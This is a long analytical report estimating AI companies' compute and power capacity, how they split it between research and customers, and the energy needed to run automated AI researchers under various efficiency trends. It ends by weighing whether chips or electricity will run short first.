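Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside predictions that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a projection by the newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic will have 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028.

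Spending gives a rough check on the 2026 forecast. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year. If capacity grew steadily through 2025, OpenAI paid about $14 billion per gigawatt that year and Anthropic about $10 billion. At those rates, $40 billion a year pays for 3 to 4 gigawatts. Another four or five months of growth at 4x per year would bring that to 5 to 7 gigawatts by the end of December, so the forecast looks reasonable. The forecast could still be too high, because Anthropic has been renting some capacity on short terms at higher prices.

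SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, reported 1.0 gigawatts of computing capacity on March 31, 2026. By the middle of the year it had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, but it had rented one whole data center and possibly part of another to Anthropic, which left about 1.1 million for its own laboratory. Adding what each company owns to what each company rents would count the rented chips twice.

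### Contracted, built and in use

The largest published gigawatt figures are for contracts. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of Anthropic's power sources, reports that the company had contracted 15 gigawatts as of October 2026. Contracts for specific sites cover only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that, so about 5 to 9 gigawatts has no identified location yet.

A company statement on the website of GIC, an Anthropic investor, lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, 5 gigawatts of Google-designed chips from Google and Broadcom, and the SpaceX capacity. When Anthropic (2026) announced the Google and Broadcom agreement in April, it expected the first of those chips to start operating in 2027.

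Much of this capacity is not yet available, as Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show. On June 30, the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry a right to terminate. From early 2027, either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose capacity it already uses before the replacement is ready.

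OpenAI has also contracted for far more capacity than it runs. In April 2026, it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. Four months earlier, it was running 1.9 gigawatts worldwide. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, it had signed 3 of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, while pausing a project in Britain and dropping one in Norway.

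Near-term plans can slip too. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to finish the year with about 2.4 gigawatts, but OpenAI later announced 1.9. A delay might explain the difference, or the 2.4 figure might include cooling and other overhead.

A finished site also supplies less power to its computers than it draws from the grid. Parekh describes a campus in Louisiana that will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing. If Anthropic's 15 gigawatts were all measured at the grid connection, the same ratio would leave about 11 gigawatts for chips and their servers. New chips also take time to install, and Epoch AI assumes they start operating between six weeks and six months after they are sold.

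The 1.9 gigawatts is what OpenAI's equipment could draw at its peak, and its average consumption was presumably lower. Epoch AI counts a rented chip as used whether or not it is busy, and does not estimate how often chips are idle.

### Research, training and customers

OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and development and about half to serve customers, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, research and development had the larger share, and most of that went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models.

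Anthropic devotes more compute to research than to serving customers. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts its 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training models and about $2.7 billion for serving customers, a split of 60 to 40. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

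These splits measure money, which doesn't match electricity exactly because a dollar buys more power on some contracts than on others. The two companies also keep their accounts differently. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which made up roughly a tenth of its total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, and these may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including them would raise the customers' share of OpenAI's computing above half.

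A company can quickly change how it divides its power. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarizes an interview in which Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described using the same chips to develop models, speed up internal work and serve customers. Rao also said Anthropic will protect a minimum allocation for model development even when that makes customers harder to serve, according to notes in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

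However, moving chips away from customers is expensive. Parekh reports that investors and analysts estimate the Louisiana campus could bring in $1.3 billion a month if it served only customers, compared with about $200 million a month to lease its chips. For a company with customers waiting, the revenue lost by giving 245 megawatts to internal researchers would be several times the cost of the chips and far more than the cost of the electricity.

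### AI 2027's division

Company accounts don't break down research computing any further, so estimates of how much would go to automated researchers come from forecasts. The most detailed forecast is AI 2027, which describes its division of computing as a best guess. The last column divides the 10 gigawatts that AI 2027 projects for the leading company in December 2027 among 600,000 copies, assuming that power use is proportional to computing.

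| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | Power per copy, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.3 kW |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 3.7 kW |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | 5.8 kW |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 1.0 kW |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% | 2.2 kW |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% | 0.7 kW |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.7 kW |

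The forecast allocates almost six times as much computing to experiments as to running the AI researchers. Once AI does the research, there are more ideas than chips to test them, so the company puts more chips into testing. It uses only 6% of its computing to run researchers, because a larger share would produce more ideas but leave fewer chips to test them.

The shares going to other uses shrink to make room. The company keeps its largest training runs at about the same absolute size through 2027 while its fleet grows, so their share falls by half. It also delays releasing its best models because they are worth more to it as researchers than as products, and the customers' share drops to 13%.

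Only the monitoring share doesn't follow from the forecast's own reasoning. The forecast assumes that a model using a tenth of the compute checks half of all the text that customers and AI researchers process. Monitoring should therefore take a twentieth of those two groups' combined share, or about 1% of the fleet in late 2027, but the table has 4%. Correcting this would free 3% of the fleet, half as much as the AI researchers use.

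AI 2027's starting figure for experiments is more doubtful. It gives them 4% of OpenAI's computing in 2024, but Epoch AI found that experiments and other research took most of the company's research and development computing that year. The estimates differ partly because a large trial run could count as either training or an experiment. In 2025, half of OpenAI's computing went to research and development. If most of that was again for experiments and similar work, they already used more than a quarter of the company's computing, and a rise to 35% would be modest.

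AI 2027's forecast of the leading company's overall size has held up better. It projected that the leader would average a million H100-equivalents in 2025, and OpenAI probably averaged about 900,000. AI 2027's figure of 10 gigawatts for the end of 2027 is close to OpenAI's own forecast and to the 9.5 gigawatts projected for Anthropic.

### How many workers a real fleet could run

If OpenAI had used all 1.9 gigawatts to run AI workers at the end of 2025, they would have had about 46 million kilowatt-hours a day. The cautious planning figure for a workday of 10 million tokens is 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours, so this would be enough for 15 to 46 million human-equivalent workers. Scaling Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents up to the whole fleet gives 25 million.

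The table extends this to a 5-gigawatt company, the size forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. It assumes that the chips are always busy and that every worker completes one workday a day. The 20 kilowatt-hours in the last row is the top of the range from the better desk estimates. It is also about the energy that 600 million tokens take on busy modern chips, if a day of research needs that many.

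| Energy per workday | Workers on 1.9 GW, all inference | Workers on 5 GW, all inference | Workers on 5 GW with a 6% share | Whole-project power per worker at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 46 million | 120 million | 7.2 million | 0.7 kW |
| 3 kWh | 15 million | 40 million | 2.4 million | 2.1 kW |
| 20 kWh | 2.3 million | 6 million | 360,000 | 14 kW |

Even the smallest number in the table is far larger than the human workforce at any AI company. A company with 5 gigawatts could use 6% of its power to run hundreds of thousands of automated workers at the least favorable rate, and millions at the other rates, if the models could do the work.

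Whole-project power per worker is the running power divided by the share of the fleet that runs AI researchers, so it depends on how the company chooses to use its chips. At a 6% share, it is about 17 times the running power. If the company raised the share to 20%, the 2.1 kilowatts in the middle row would fall to 0.6.

AI 2027's 17 kilowatts per copy looks much higher than most of these figures because each copy does far more than one person's work. By the forecast's conversion, a copy in late 2027 thinks about 37 times as fast as a person, so working around the clock it completes about 110 human workdays each day. The whole project then uses 3.6 kilowatt-hours per human-equivalent workday, or 150 megawatts to do the work of a million people. If the extra speed added nothing, each copy would complete only three workdays a day, and the project would use about 130 kilowatt-hours per workday,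 or 5.6 gigawatts for the same work.

Some of the 17 kilowatts has little to do with research. The researchers and their experiments alone use 6.8 kilowatts per copy. A company could not power only those, though, because serving customers pays for the rest of the project and new training runs turn the research into better models.

The forecast's division also leaves very little computing for experiments per workday. The forecast assumes that in 2024, 1,000 employees shared 10,000 H100s for experiments, or 240 H100-hours per person per day. In late 2027, each copy has nearly 9 H100-equivalents, almost as many as an employee had, but it does 110 workdays of work in the time an employee does one, so it has only about 2 H100-hours for each workday. How much this would slow research depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

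### What internal agents use now

The totals and splits above don't show how much electricity AI companies now use to run research agents. A company's agents run on the same chips as its experiments and its customers' requests, and its accounts presumably group their cost with other research and development spending. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure of how it allocates its computing. A regular figure for internal agents alone would show how much electricity they use at that company.

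Staff spending on tokens gives a rough estimate of the power OpenAI uses for its employees' inference. If 5,000 employees, an invented number, each used $600 of inference per working day, the total would be $750 million a year. The $600 figure was the median for OpenAI's researchers in August 2026. The total is 1.5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend on computing in 2026, and the same share of a 5-gigawatt fleet would be 75 megawatts. If the $600 is at customer prices, the computing costs OpenAI less than that, and the power is also below 75 megawatts. An estimate based on tokens and the energy use of busy modern chips gives only 3 to 5 megawatts.

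Both results are below the 4% that AI 2027 expected for 2026, which would be 200 megawatts. They could easily be too low, because a median doesn't capture the heaviest users, who may account for most of the tokens. Spending per person might also leave out agents that run without an employee directing them.

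## Trends in efficiency: how many researchers a gigawatt could run in later years

A gigawatt of running power supports 24 million human-equivalent workers if a workday takes 1 kilowatt-hour, and 1.2 million if it takes 20. Both figures assume present chips and models. Chips do more work per watt each year, and small models keep catching up with the large models of a year or two earlier. But AI companies use much of the saving to run larger models for longer on each task, so the energy the best available AI researcher needs for a workday could fall quickly or hardly at all.

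### Chips

AI 2027 uses a trend from Epoch AI in which computation per watt grows by a factor of 1.26 a year. The chips in the forecast improve slightly more slowly. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and draws 1.7 times the power, so it does 1.47 times as much computation per watt. In the forecast, the next generation reaches 1.81 times the H100's efficiency, which works out to a factor of 1.22 a year over the three years from 2024 to 2027.

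Epoch AI's current figure, in *AI energy use*, is higher, at roughly 1.4 times a year. That is the same rate as in its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which came out before the B200 was on sale. This rate describes the nominal speed of the best chips available, and a company's fleet lags behind because it keeps older chips running. OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt grew by a factor of about 1.33 a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from the company's power capacity, so this isn't independent evidence. A rate between 1.25 and 1.4 times a year seems safe.

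Nominal speed understates how much newer chips help agents, because agents' long records make memory as important as arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. In Li's figures, agent work per unit of computing speed rose by a factor of 1.8 in a year. Combined with the gain in computation per watt, that is about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much agent work per watt. This is only one year's result, and some of the gain probably came from linking 72 chips in a rack, a change that a company can make only once.

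### Serving software and smaller models

Better software gets more tokens from the same chip. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX*, contrast the yearly jumps from new hardware with the steady software gains in between. They give no general yearly rate for software, and one is hard to establish. Engineers fix the worst inefficiencies first, so nobody should expect the B200's 1.7-fold gain in six weeks to continue at the same pace, which would compound to a hundredfold gain in a year. A factor of 1.7 is a fair minimum for a new model's first year, and later years presumably bring less.

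Smaller models probably save more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes distillation, in which a company trains a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one. A company can also train a model to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

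Some of this progress is visible in the hardware needed to run models. Epoch AI found that the performance of the best models becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year. A model has to be smaller to fit on a home computer, so this progress isn't only a matter of developers charging less.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. In a separate work in progress, they tried to remove the effects of hardware and competition, and estimated that inference efficiency rises by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. That range covers serving software and smaller models together. Multiplying it by 1.25 to 1.4 to account for better chips implies that the energy needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 4 to 14 a year.

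### The price of a given performance

The fastest recent estimate is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures the trend from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to 2021.

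For example, an OpenAI model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, at a price of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, which means the price fell by a factor of about 80 per year. This is much faster than the average, probably because the comparison starts soon after models first reached that score.

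The price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 75 a year when that level is new, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first companies to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The yearly factor is also higher for mathematics (16 to 19) than for game-based puzzles (7 to 10). An earlier Epoch AI analysis found factors from 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

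Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a far lower rate from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu estimated each model's quality from its benchmark scores and found that prices at constant quality fell by a factor of 2.1 a year over 2025 and 2026. The two rates differ at least partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market. The higher rate is more relevant to an AI company, which can choose its most efficient model. Benchmarks are a weak basis for either estimate, however. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the result shifted by a factor of 1.6 a year.

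### From price to energy

Electricity accounts for less than a tenth of a token's price, so a company can cut that price tenfold without using less energy. It may be dropping a launch premium or selling at a loss to win customers. Its chips may also have become cheaper without using less power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, somewhat faster than performance per watt.

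Prices can also understate the improvement in efficiency, as they do when a company's margin is rising quickly. Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose so much in 2026 that the cost of delivering a dollar's worth of tokens fell by more than half.

The slower rate of 4.7 times a year is a better starting point for an energy estimate, because competition has had two years to remove the launch premium. Dividing it by 1.49 to remove the effect of cheaper chips leaves a factor of 3.2 for software and smaller models. Multiplying that by 1.25 to 1.4 for the yearly improvement in computation per watt implies that energy use falls by a factor of about 4 a year, which is at the bottom of the range derived from Gundlach and colleagues.

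Direct reports of energy use show larger gains. Ars Technica's *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x* (2025) covers Google's finding that the energy used per AI query fell 33-fold in one year. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the fall in energy per AI task at tenfold or more a year. But a company can answer many short questions with a very small model, which may not be good enough for research. The agency notes that reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text, so a user who moves from chatting to running agents can cancel two or three years of tenfold annual improvement.

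| What improves | Factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per watt | 1.25 to 1.4 | AI 2027, Epoch AI |
| Agent work per unit of computing speed | 1.8, in one year | Li |
| Serving software | At least 1.7 in a new model's first year | SemiAnalysis |
| All inference software, including smaller models | 3 to 10 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Lowest price of a benchmark score | 13 | Roodman and Bye |
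| Market price at constant quality | 2.1 | Zhu |
| Energy of a Google AI query | 33, in one year | Ars Technica |

### Thirty million researchers on the same chips

Automated researchers could speed up these trends. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers how far software advances alone could improve AI if computing power stayed constant. It starts with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In one illustrative scenario, 30,000 such copies become 30 million superhuman researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

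The calculation uses "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. For AI development it has grown about tenfold a year, so six years at that pace would bring a millionfold gain. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that this gain might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. The copies and their speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for greater capability and for the extra energy that speed requires.

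If the same chips run the researchers throughout, total power use stays about the same, so power per copy falls by a factor of 1,000 and energy per human-equivalent workday by a factor of 4,000. These figures don't count the copies' greater ability. Forethought gives no power figures, so the table assumes that a workday initially takes 1 kilowatt-hour and that copies work around the clock.

| | Start | End |
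|---|---|---|
| Copies | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Speed relative to a person | 30 | 120 |
| Human workdays completed per day | 2.7 million | 10.8 billion |
| Total running power | 110 MW | 110 MW |
| Power per copy | 3.8 kW | 3.8 W |
| Energy per workday | 1 kWh | 0.25 Wh |

Starting from 20 kilowatt-hours would raise all the power and energy figures twentyfold, to 2.3 gigawatts in total and 75 watts per copy at the end.

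At 3.8 watts, a superhuman researcher would draw about a fifth of the power of a human brain while thinking 120 times as fast. Even at its full nominal speed, an H100 performs about 7 trillion operations a second for every 3.8 watts it draws. Dividing by 120 gives about 56 billion operations a second for thinking at human speed, some 18,000 times fewer than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Carlsmith was estimating how much computing would be enough, so much less might also be enough, but no existing system comes close to showing that it would be.

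The scenario depends most on how much more efficient software can become. Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits. If the true figure is a million, the scenario would use up all the remaining improvement, and the model assumes that progress slows as software approaches the limit. The power figures depend just as much on Greenblatt's conversion, because a company could use the same gain to run fewer, more capable copies that each draw far more power.

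Each round of improvement must also make the next one easier or faster, or progress will slow. Forethought puts the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%. The estimate accounts for how a fixed stock of chips limits experiments, but it assumes nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. Forethought also gives a 60% chance that software would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. The six years in the scenario fall between the two. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in its specific numbers.

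Another objection is that some methods help large models much more than small ones. Part of the measured progress in software may therefore come from growing computing power, and would stop if that growth stopped. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. Companies probably measure software progress every few months, and their computing power doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result much.

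### Larger models that think longer

The efficiency rates apply to a fixed level of performance, but a company automating its research will usually want its best model. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year. AI 2027 assumes that the number of parameters a model uses for each token grows with the square root of its training computation, which at that rate is about 2.2-fold a year. If energy per token grew in proportion, it would cancel nearly all of the combined yearly gain of about 2.4-fold from chips and serving software.

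Better models also tend to use longer chains of reasoning. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, improves them mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. This makes each use more expensive, and the company can't spread that expense over many customers as it can with the cost of training. Epoch AI agrees that new abilities can be expensive at first, but replies that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If rebuilding a complex economic model's web interface cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would cut that to $500 in two years.

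Both can be right, because Ord tracks the best model at each date and Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability. A company would benefit from that falling cost only if it kept its automated researchers at the same level. It might do so for routine work, but small models may never be good enough for all of it. Epoch AI warns that models below some size probably can't have strong general abilities as agents, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. The same concern applies to the largest estimates of AI populations. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents, which assumes that they run on cheap models.

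There is little direct evidence on how the energy needed to run a frontier AI worker has changed. Ord suggests dividing the cost of a task by the hours it would take a person, and found that people disagreed about whether this hourly cost was rising or falling. Zhu's figures suggest that it is flat. The price of a completed task stopped falling because the number of tokens reasoning models used per task grew faster than the price per token fell.

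The estimates of energy per workday show a similar pattern. GPT-5's performance on METR's tasks in 2025 implies 0.5 to 5.3 kilowatt-hours per workday. The analyst tasks of 2026 imply 0.7 to 9 kilowatt-hours at the cautious planning rate and 0.2 to 1.8 on busy modern chips. Depending on which 2026 estimate is used, energy per workday may have risen by half or fallen about threefold in a year. The comparison is rough because both the tasks and the methods changed.

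Companies can also use efficiency gains to run copies faster, which takes more energy per token. Ostrovsky concludes that, for AI as a whole, larger models and the demand they create have outweighed the energy savings.

### From ten thousand workers to a hundred million

Suppose that the number of human-equivalent workers grows tenfold a year, from 10,000 now to 1 million in two years and 100 million in four. The schedule is invented, but it shows how fast efficiency must improve to keep electricity use under control. The table starts from 1 or 20 kilowatt-hours per workday and uses four rates of improvement:

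- **None:** larger models and longer thinking use up all the gains, as Zhu's price per task suggests.
- **Slow, 1.3 times a year:** workers get the benefit of better chips, but the company spends all the gains from software on greater ability.
- **Middling, 3 times a year:** about half of the gain at fixed performance, on a logarithmic scale, goes to saving energy.
- **Fast, 10 times a year:** nearly all of it does.

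The power figures are averages and cover only running the workers. The last two columns give the number of workers at which each path passes 1 and 10 gigawatts. A dash means the path doesn't pass that level before 100 million workers.

| Improvement | Starting kWh | 10,000 workers, now | 1 million, year 2 | 100 million, year 4 | Passes 1 GW | Passes 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.4 MW | 42 MW | 4.2 GW | 24 million | – |
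| None | 20 | 8 MW | 830 MW | 83 GW | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| Slow | 1 | 0.4 MW | 25 MW | 1.5 GW | 65 million | – |
| Slow | 20 | 8 MW | 490 MW | 29 GW | 2.2 million | 30 million |
| Middling | 1 | 0.4 MW | 5 MW | 51 MW | – | – |
| Middling | 20 | 8 MW | 93 MW | 1.0 GW | 95 million | – |
| Fast | 1 | 0.4 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.4 MW | – | – |
| Fast | 20 | 8 MW | 8 MW | 8 MW | – | – |

No path passes 100 gigawatts of running power before 100 million workers. The highest would do so at 120 million, a few weeks later.

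In the first year, the starting energy matters more than the rate of improvement, because the two starting points differ by a factor of 20, while the slow and fast rates differ by a factor of less than 8. After four years, the rate matters more. A gigawatt would then run 3.4 million to 69 million workers at the slow rate, and 97 million to 1.9 billion at the middle rate.

At the fast rate, an extreme tenfold improvement every year for four years, a gigawatt could run between 12 billion and 240 billion researchers. Each researcher's workday would take 0.1 to 2 watt-hours, about as little as at the end of Forethought's scenario. Chips would contribute only a factor of 3 or 4 to that ten-thousandfold gain, so software would have to supply nearly all of it. Physical limits on chip efficiency hardly matter here because both paths need only modest gains from chips, less than a factor of 3 over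 four years on the slow path.

Whole-project power is much higher. If running the researchers takes 6% of a project's power, as in AI 2027, the paths pass each threshold with far fewer workers:

| Improvement | Starting kWh | Project passes 1 GW | Passes 10 GW | Passes 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.4 million | 14 million | – |
| None | 20 | 72,000 | 720,000 | 7.2 million |
| Slow | 1 | 2.7 million | 37 million | – |
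| Slow | 20 | 93,000 | 1.2 million | 17 million |
| Middling | 1 | – | – | – |
| Middling | 20 | 440,000 | 36 million | – |
| Fast | 1 or 20 | – | – | – |

The leading companies already have more than a gigawatt each, so their first tens of thousands of workers would use less than 6% of their power, even at the higher starting energy of 20 kilowatt-hours per workday. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have about 10 gigawatts in 2027, so the 10-gigawatt column may soon apply to them. With no improvement in efficiency, a company with 10 gigawatts would reach the 6% share at 720,000 workers, again at 20 kilowatt-hours per workday. At the middle rate of improvement, it could run 36 million.

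## Whether chips or electricity run short first: evidence from supply

To grow from 5 gigawatts to 10 in a year, an AI company has to buy chips and find buildings with enough power to run them. In 2026, AI companies were short of both. Electricity was the tighter limit at many American sites, though probably by less than reports of chips sitting unused suggest.

### How to tell the shortages apart

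If chips run short first, powered halls stand empty, whereas if electricity does, finished chips sit in storage, earning nothing and losing value as newer models come out. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that the big cloud companies buy servers only months before a site opens, so that they don't hold chips they can't plug in. A growing stock of idle chips therefore suggests that power has arrived later than the buyers expected.

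| What to look at | If chips are short | If electricity is short |
|---|---|---|
| Idle equipment | Powered halls with empty racks | Finished racks in storage |
| Deliveries | Buyers pay to receive chips sooner | Buyers postpone deliveries |
| Old chips | Owners keep running them | Owners replace them with chips that do more work per watt |
| Financing | AI companies prepay chip makers | Chip makers help pay for sites |
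| Choice of site | Companies pick large, cheap sites | Companies accept small or distant ones |

The table omits the rental price of chips because it rises whether chips or electricity run short. A customer who rents a chip also rents the powered building around it. 龙 reports in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* that Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.01 an hour in October 2026, 40% above the low in January. That means working chips were scarce, but it doesn't show whether the shortage was of chips or electricity.

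### The case for chips

In AI 2027's forecast, chip supply limits the growth of computing power through 2027. An AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this packaging, and the Korean company SK Hynix makes most of the memory. AI 2027 projects that the raw capacity for both will double each year. It then divides that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which leaves growth of about 1.65 times a year. Better designs multiply this by 1.35, so the computing power of each year's new chips is about 2.2 times that of the previous year's.

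The forecast calculates the power requirement from the number of chips, giving 29 gigawatts worldwide in 2026 and 62 in 2027. The leading company's 10 gigawatts would be about 0.8% of US generating capacity, which makes electricity look plentiful.

That percentage is misleading because homes, offices and factories already depend on most of the capacity. New capacity is a better comparison. AI 2027 projects that total US capacity will grow by 70 gigawatts, from 1,280 to 1,350, and that AI in the United States will use 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027. If the US share of AI power was the same at the end of 2024 as in that projection, US AI would need about 42 gigawatts more over the three years, or about 60% of the new capacity. Some of that capacity is presumably solar and wind, which can't run at full output around the clock.

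*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* also ranks packaging as the most urgent limit, and expects it to ease only between 2029 and 2031. Memory comes next, easing in 2028 or 2029, and electricity becomes a limit from about 2030. To support the ranking, the article imagines that humanity gives half of its advanced chip production and half of its electricity to AI workers:

| Half of the world's | GPUs supported | AI workers supported |
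|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 40 million | 75 million |
| Fast memory | 80 million | 150 million |
| Advanced silicon wafers | 240 million | 450 million |
| Electricity | 1.13 billion | 2.6 billion |

The comparison greatly overstates the supply of electricity relative to chips. The chip rows show only one year's production, and manufacturers add new chips every year. The electricity row shows 1,700 gigawatts that people already use for everything else, and nobody could redirect that much power to data centers.

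The article's own numbers lead to a different answer if we consider how much new power the chips would need. At its figure of about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, the 40 million GPUs in the packaging row would take 60 gigawatts, almost as much as the 66 gigawatts it gives for all the world's data centers. The GPU count looks far too high, since a full year's packaging would come to 80 million, while AI 2027 projects 16 million H100-sized chips for 2026. But even 16 million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each would need 24 gigawatts, so the power supply of the world's data centers would have to grow by more than a third in a year.

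Actual chip supply has roughly kept up with the forecasts. Epoch AI's count of about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide is a little below the 18 million that AI 2027 projected for the end of 2025, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The article on digital employees estimates that TSMC's packaging lines can process 680,000 wafers in 2026, but gives no source. According to a headline listed beside *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* (李), the bank UBS raised its forecast of packaging capacity in September 2026 and expects large growth over this year's level.

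Memory supply seems tighter. The article on digital employees reports that the three main manufacturers have sold all their output through 2026. This shows that more chips would find buyers, but not that the buyers would be able to run them.

### The case for electricity

The most direct evidence comes from Amazon, which rents computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* describes internal emails, first reported by Business Insider, about racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion each month after that. Some of its American sites had room for the racks but not enough power to turn them on, so Amazon stored them in warehouses. One team complained that it had no clear forecast of when the racks would be installed.

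Amazon disputes part of this account. SecurityDog (2026) reports in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* that a spokesperson confirmed the company regularly stores finished hardware near its sites and called this normal practice, but denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a plan for installing it.

The quantity is also smaller than it appears in dollars. At the GB300's capital cost of about $37 a watt, $5 billion buys roughly 130 megawatts of equipment. 龙 cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that Amazon operates 13.9 gigawatts of data centers. Even if every rack from August through October had gone into storage, the stock would equal only about 2% of that. The 13.9 gigawatts may be too large, which would make the percentage higher. *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026) also uses Cleanview's records, but gives 13.2 gigawatts for all the operating US data centers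 it covers, less than the figure for Amazon alone. The two totals must count different things.

The emails also contain evidence of a chip shortage. Amazon used to take ownership of racks when they reached the data center, but it now takes and pays for them earlier because another buyer might otherwise get them. A company that expected chips to remain plentiful would have let the supplier keep them until the power was ready.

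EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that data center developers across the U.S. may be 32 gigawatts short by 2028, or 34% of what they need. That implies a need of about 94 gigawatts and a supply of about 62. The estimate already includes power that developers generate themselves. 李's summary of the bank's base case lists about 19 gigawatts from gas turbines and engines at data centers and 6 gigawatts from one manufacturer's fuel cells.

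This brings the electricity shortage forward by about two years compared with the article on digital employees. That article forecasts 60 million installed GPUs in 2030, which would need about 90 gigawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each. AI reaches roughly the same size in both forecasts before power becomes a problem. However, Morgan Stanley calculates the gap from its own forecast of chip sales. If factories produce fewer chips than the bank expects, part of the gap will disappear even without new power plants.

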